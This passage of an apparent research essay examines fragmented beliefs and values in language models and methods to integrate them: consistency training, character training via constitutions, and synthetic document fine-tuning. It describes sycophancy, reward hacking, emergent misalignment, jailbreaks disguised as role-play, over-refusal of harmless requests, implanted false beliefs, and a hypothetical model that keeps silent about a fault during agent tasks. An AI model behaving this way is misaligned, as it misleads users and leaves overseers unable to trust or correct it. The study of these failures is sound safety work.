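If the weights hold the values, a correct answer has to list the rows and how often each applies. If the instance holds them, the researcher should ask the instance doing the job while it works, and should treat a survey of other instances as a poll of a population. If the persona holds them, the researcher has to specify which one. Most people who ask what a chatbot values probably mean the assistant, whose values may be quite stable. But an employer with a perfect description of the assistant's values still wouldn't know how often some other persona will be doing the work.

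## What would integrate the fragments

An employer would have less to worry about if a model had the same beliefs and priorities in every job. *Integration* is any process after which information or values held in separate fragments guide behaviour together, with conflicts resolved. Lewis integrated his two pictures of Princeton when he considered them side by side. Philosophers have described two ways this can happen in people. Someone can think a problem through, or something can bring conflicting fragments into use at once.

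### Thinking a problem through

In an example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty has an associate offer Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", and &, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but few people could see that at a glance, and Watson at first thinks it might well be true.

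Before deciding, Watson considers each half of the sentence separately. The first half is true exactly when it is sunny, and the second exactly when it is windy and not sunny. The whole sentence would therefore be true only if it were both sunny and not sunny, so he declines the bet.

In the access table, attending to part of the sentence puts Watson in a new condition c, where some logical information O_c is obvious to him. Elga and Rayo suppose that this information then spreads to every row d of his table:

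P_d(·) becomes P_d(· | O_c)

The probabilities in each row change as if he had just learned O_c there. After enough steps, Moriarty's sentence has a probability of zero in every row. Elga and Rayo call this a toy model. It assumes perfect memory, and they think a more general version would probably leave some rows unchanged.

They treat the decision to think as a choice like any other. Watson attends to a fresh part of the sentence rather than a childhood memory because the probabilities he is using at that moment make the fresh part more likely to save him money. So an agent may never start a useful train of thought if the fragment in use gives it no reason to expect a benefit. Lewis, for example, had a clear picture of the town on Nassau Street and no reason to question it.

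This kind of reasoning supplies missing information, but it can't settle a conflict like Lewis's. The logical information that spreads through Watson's table is compatible with every row. Lewis's two fragments were each consistent already, so more logic would have left them as they were. They would have had to exchange information about the town itself. Suppose they gave these probabilities to three possible layouts:

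| Layout | Street fragment | Railway fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Both run east–west | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Both run north–south | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Street east–west, railway north–south | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Updating the street fragment on the claim that the railway runs north–south rules out the first layout and raises the fragment's probability that both run north–south to 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. Updating the railway fragment on the claim that the street runs east–west raises its probability that both run east–west to 0.8. The fragments still disagree, because each now favours the layout the other favoured before. If both fragments are updated on both claims, only the third layout is left, and Lewis has to give up the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, which is the one he actually kept. Integration therefore needs a way to decide which beliefs to give up.

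### When conflicting fragments meet

Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe what people do about a contradiction once they have noticed it. Two contradictory beliefs in one fragment cause dissonance, an unpleasant feeling that people try to get rid of. A person can distract herself or get drunk, but the feeling returns because the contradiction is still there. A more lasting remedy is to give up one of the beliefs. Her choice usually depends more on how strongly she identifies with each belief than on how much evidence she has for it. She can also *sequester* a belief by moving it to another fragment, where it loses its connections to the beliefs she was reasoning with and so is less likely to come to mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that people ever really erase beliefs for such reasons. If people don't, sequestering may be the usual outcome.

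A contradiction between two fragments causes no discomfort while one of them is inactive. If a reminder activates both, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to merge. The person would delete or isolate the weaker belief, and the remaining information would form a new, consistent fragment. They call this speculative, but their evidence is that people who have changed their attitude find it hard to recover the old one and tend to think they have always held the new one. They also allow that two fragments might agree for a while without merging, and later diverge again.

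Merging may be rare in any case. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a fragment stays inactive unless something triggers a search for its heading, and that the search stops once it finds that heading. This saves effort and lets people act sensibly despite holding inconsistent beliefs, but it also means they seldom discover the inconsistency.

Sequestering is easy to mistake for a real change of mind if you test people only once. Psychologists have reduced people's implicit biases in experiments, then retested the same people after a short delay and found that the biases had returned. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the treatment changed only the copy of the bias that was active at the time.

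### Why it can be better to stay divided

Egan argues that whether a more unified mind is more rational depends on where its beliefs come from. If someone has an unreliable way of forming beliefs and can't stop using it, she is better off keeping the resulting beliefs separate from her others. Otherwise she will combine them, draw further false conclusions, and act on the results everywhere. He also imagines a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that there is no causation. She can't play billiards on that assumption, so perhaps she should argue from it in the seminar room and ignore it at the billiard table.

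Limited attention is another reason for beliefs to be divided. Someone driving around Baltimore does well to use her beliefs about Baltimore and set aside her beliefs about New Brunswick. Egan would criticise her only if she did the reverse. On this view, a divided mind works well if the right information is available in the right place, and counting fragments doesn't measure that.

Quarantine is useful in a language model. A model that writes a novel about a hollow Moon should keep that premise out of its advice to space agencies. When GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code and then praised Nazis in unrelated conversations, a division between coding and everything else would have limited the damage, but it would also have hidden the problem from anyone who tested the model only in ordinary conversation. A person who quarantines a belief presumably has some idea that it is doubtful, but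 a model whose behavior depends on a cue learned in training may give its users and developers no such warning.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

We can criticize a model for being divided only if it ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational, as a person with contradictory beliefs is, from being *arational*. The norms of rationality don't apply to something arational, such as a toaster.

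Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is generally arational. A belief is defective if it is false, even if it is useful. An internal state of a purely predictive model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. Since people contradict each other in the training text, an accurate model of that text will be incoherent too. Later training can change this by rewarding the model for truthful answers. Its internal states then acquire truth as a goal, and truths can't contradict one another. They conclude that models trained in this way ought to be coherent, just as people ought to be.

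To apply the norm to degrees of belief, they need a way to measure them. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probability it gives to all the ways of assenting, as(p), with the probability it gives to all the ways of dissenting, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes the subject, its degree of belief is 0.75. For a fragmented model, this value is the entry for only one row of the table, and asking the same question late in a long conversation might give a different value.

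Their case for coherence uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between degrees of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Suppose a model believes both p and its negation to degree 0.7. Whichever is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A model that believed each to degree 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

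Each fragment is coherent, so this argument doesn't apply to any one of them, but a similar calculation applies to the agent as a whole. The invented model assigns a software fault a 0.6 probability of causing harm in a chat and a 0.1 probability in an agent task. If it faces the same fault equally often in both, its average squared error is (0.16 + 0.81)/2 = 0.485 if harm follows and (0.36 + 0.01)/2 = 0.185 if it doesn't. A model that used 0.35 in both settings would have errors of about 0.42 and 0.12, so it would be more accurate whether or not harm follows.

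Egan's point still holds despite the calculation, because the unified state an agent can reach may be a bad one. In one of his examples, the evidence supports a claim, but the agent can only disbelieve it everywhere or believe it in one fragment and suspend judgement in another. Suppose the claim is true. Disbelief, at a credence of 0.1, gives a squared error of 0.81. Using 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half gives an average squared error of 0.13.

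Hofweber and colleagues thought that norms for updating beliefs over time did not apply to the models of 2024, because they saw no clear sense in which a model receives evidence. That view looks less secure now that models use tools, and Shapira and colleagues have found that models follow more accurate sources more often. More importantly, Hofweber and colleagues discuss only beliefs, leaving desires for later work. Their argument relies on the aim of truth, but a ranking of honesty above comfort isn't obviously true or false, so the argument gives no reason to integrate two value fragments.

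### Three results that look alike

Suppose a developer wants the invented model to stop giving 0.6 in chats and 0.1 in agent tasks. After some intervention, the model gives the same number whenever she asks. That could mean several things:

| Result | How to check for it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the tested prompts | Repeat the test with new wording and new faults | The model has learned the answer to a type of question |
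| Agreement that carries over to new contexts | Ask in settings that played no part in the intervention | The old belief survives behind a rarer trigger |
| Resolution of the conflict | Check what the model does and infers, and try to bring the old belief back | The belief that won may be false |

Only resolution counts as integration. Safety training that works in chats but doesn't carry over to agent tasks gets only as far as the first row, and a belief that the model has in effect sequestered may pass every check in the second. Testing a finite set of contexts can't rule out that some untested context still triggers the belief, so evidence that a conflict has been resolved is always a matter of degree.

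### Bringing the answers together

The simplest method, which resembles what happened to Lewis, is to paste the model's two conflicting answers into one conversation, with the reasons for each, and ask the model to resolve the disagreement. Both answers are then in the context, so the network can compare them as it writes. But the next conversation starts with the same division, whereas the merged fragment that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe would persist.

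A pasted answer also only reports what another fragment concluded, and the model has to evaluate it using the fragment now active. In a chat, this may favor the chat fragment's own answer. The user can check for this by giving the same two answers to an instance in the middle of an agent task. If the chat instance settles on 0.6 and the other on 0.1, seeing both answers hasn't integrated the fragments.

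Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a related technique called self-refinement, along with six other methods of making models more consistent. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, is told to review and improve it, and is then trained on the improved version. They used models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Self-refinement reduced reward hacking in about 80 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in about three quarters, but sycophancy got worse more often than it got better. The model saw only one draft at a time, so the study doesn't show how well models settle a conflict between two answers.

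Written reasoning before the answer works more like Watson's train of thought, since a fact the model recalls early is available later. Models could name the birthplace of Russ's spouse once they had written down who the spouse was. Although reasoning makes a single instance more consistent, it can make separate instances disagree more, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. Watson would have reached the same conclusion on any day, because a contradiction holds wherever one starts, whereas a model reasoning about whether a fault matters can start from different considerations and reach different conclusions.

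### Training for the same answer

*Consistency training* changes a model's weights so that it behaves the same way across prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both pair a clean prompt, such as a plain question, with a wrapped prompt that adds a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

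In the first version, bias-augmented consistency training, the model answers the clean prompt and then trains to give that answer, y, to the wrapped one. Training reduces

−log Pr(y | wrapped prompt)

which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The second version, activation consistency training, ignores the answer. It trains the network to process the end of the wrapped prompt, where the two prompts have the same words, with nearly the same activations as it had for the clean prompt. A preliminary experiment suggested that this would help. When Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the wrapped one, it avoided sycophantic answers 86 per cent of the time instead of 49 per cent.

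Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but the first prevented more *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a role for the model to play. On one set of jailbreaks, the first version cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. Averaged over two sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time after the first version and 38.1 per cent after the second. The first version also made Gemini refuse substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful.

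The improvement carried over to some extent. The researchers tested for sycophancy on different questions from those used in training and included jailbreaks that the model hadn't trained on, but the cues were still of the same general kinds. Persona drift would be a harder case, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Gautam and colleagues that used consistency training to reduce it.

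Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to give consistent answers without its internal processing becoming consistent. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers to clean and wrapped prompts, its activations for the two moved further apart. The model might have learned to detect the cue and correct for it, leaving its original response to the cue in place. There are other possible explanations, since a network can reach the same conclusion by different routes without holding conflicting beliefs. But if the training had simply removed the difference between the prompts, we would expect the activations to have moved closer together.

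The method also requires someone to decide which cues a model should ignore. In one of Irpan and colleagues' examples, the question "What is 2 + 2?" comes with a statement that a maths expert usually gives a certain wrong answer. Ignoring that statement is sensible, but an expert's opinion is often evidence. A model that learned to ignore all experts would be more consistent but less rational, much as the models that became less sycophantic also became less willing to accept good corrections. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much, and that their tests for this weren't exhaustive.

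### Character training and constitutions

Developers also try to give a model the same character in every setting. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution compares Claude to an actor who can change his voice and play many parts while his own values stay the same. In terms of the access table, V should be the same in every row, though tone may differ.

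One way to train on such a document is to have the model criticise and revise its own answers according to the written principles, then train on the revised answers. Unlike consistency training, this doesn't require the developer to assume that the model already behaves well on some clean prompt, because the text specifies what the model should value.

Maiya and colleagues tested a method of this kind in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three openly available models 11 characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. These characters withstood hostile prompts better than characters created with instructions or by steering the activations, which is evidence that values instilled this way carry over to new contexts. The method works for bad characters as well as good ones.

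A constitution is evidence of what a developer wants, but a model can recite it without following it. The models that Lu and colleagues studied already had an assistant character and still drifted from it when users confided in them. A character-trained model therefore needs testing in such conversations.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

The most thorough tests of integration come from attempts to give models false beliefs. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a language model write many documents that take an invented fact for granted, then train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted by this and other methods.

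They tested whether the implanted fact affected answers to related questions, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it. They also checked whether the belief survived challenges from others and the model's own scrutiny, and used probes of the activations to see whether the network represented it in the same way as its genuine knowledge. Together these come close to a test for resolution. A model that has merely learned to repeat a sentence should fail on the estimates, and one that has compartmentalised the fact should return to its old belief under pressure.

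Training the model on synthetic documents often produced deep belief in the implanted fact, while stating the fact in the prompt or editing the network directly did not. This fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view that a belief is harder to dislodge when many fragments contain it, since the documents present the fact in many settings and a direct edit changes it in one place. But it would also fit a single store of beliefs that needs many examples before it changes. When the implanted fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the belief was brittle, and the network represented it differently from real knowledge. In those cases, the training seems to have added a competing belief without removing the original.

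The same method could in principle integrate a divided model. A developer could write documents in which the invented software fault is as dangerous in agent tasks as in chats, then run the depth tests in both settings. However, some of the beliefs that passed these tests most convincingly were false, so the results would show how thoroughly the model believes something but not whether it should.

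### Which fragment should win

Africa and Mani's experiments show that training for consistency alone can make a fault worse. They first trained 108 models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults each, then applied seven methods of consistency training to them. The training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and had little overall effect on models that had learned misleading shortcuts for rating restaurant reviews. All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, and sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

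The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agreed. They then agreed with users who stated it incorrectly. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove brittle bad behaviour and strengthen bad behaviour that is coherent and stable. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use consistency training against fragments, because a fragment is by definition coherent and, within its own settings, fairly stable. Training a model to agree with itself inside those settings may only strengthen the fragment.

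They also prove when choosing among a model's own answers will make things worse. Suppose the model produces k answers and a scoring rule, such as the model's own confidence, picks the highest-scoring one for training. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, selection increases the share of bad answers, and a larger k increases it further. In an extreme case, 30 per cent of answers are sycophantic and these always score highest. With three answers to choose from, the rule picks a sycophantic one unless all three are honest, which happens with probability

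1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If sycophantic answers always scored lowest, the rule would pick one with probability 0.3³, or about 0.03. The rule and the pressure to agree are the same in both cases. In practice, selection wasn't the main cause of the improvements. Much of the drop in the brittle faults also occurred when the models trained on their own answers without any selection, which suggests that the extra training itself reduced the faults.

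Irpan and colleagues got a different result for sycophancy, probably because they started from ordinary models. They also warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by choosing which behaviour to reinforce before training began, keeping only examples where the model already behaved well on the clean prompt.

When beliefs conflict, Egan suggests giving up the one with less evidence, though he doesn't think anyone has found a general principle for doing this. Making the beliefs agree isn't enough, because the invented model would gain accuracy by using 0.35 in both settings but would gain more by using 0.6 if harm does follow from most such faults. How strongly a belief is held is a poor guide to whether to keep it, since people often keep the belief they identify with, and a language model may keep whichever one its training text repeated most.

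Evidence about the world doesn't settle conflicts between values. The version of the invented model with a value fragment cares less about the harm in agent tasks than in chats. If a developer asks it in a chat which policy it endorses, it chooses reporting the fault, but if she asks during an agent task, it chooses silence, because each fragment endorses its own policy.

She therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on which fragment is in use. A published constitution or the interests of the people the fault would harm can provide one. She should also check that the two settings call for the same ranking. A model that comforts a grieving user and bluntly corrects an engineer may be following one sensible policy in both conversations, and training it to treat both users alike would make it worse.
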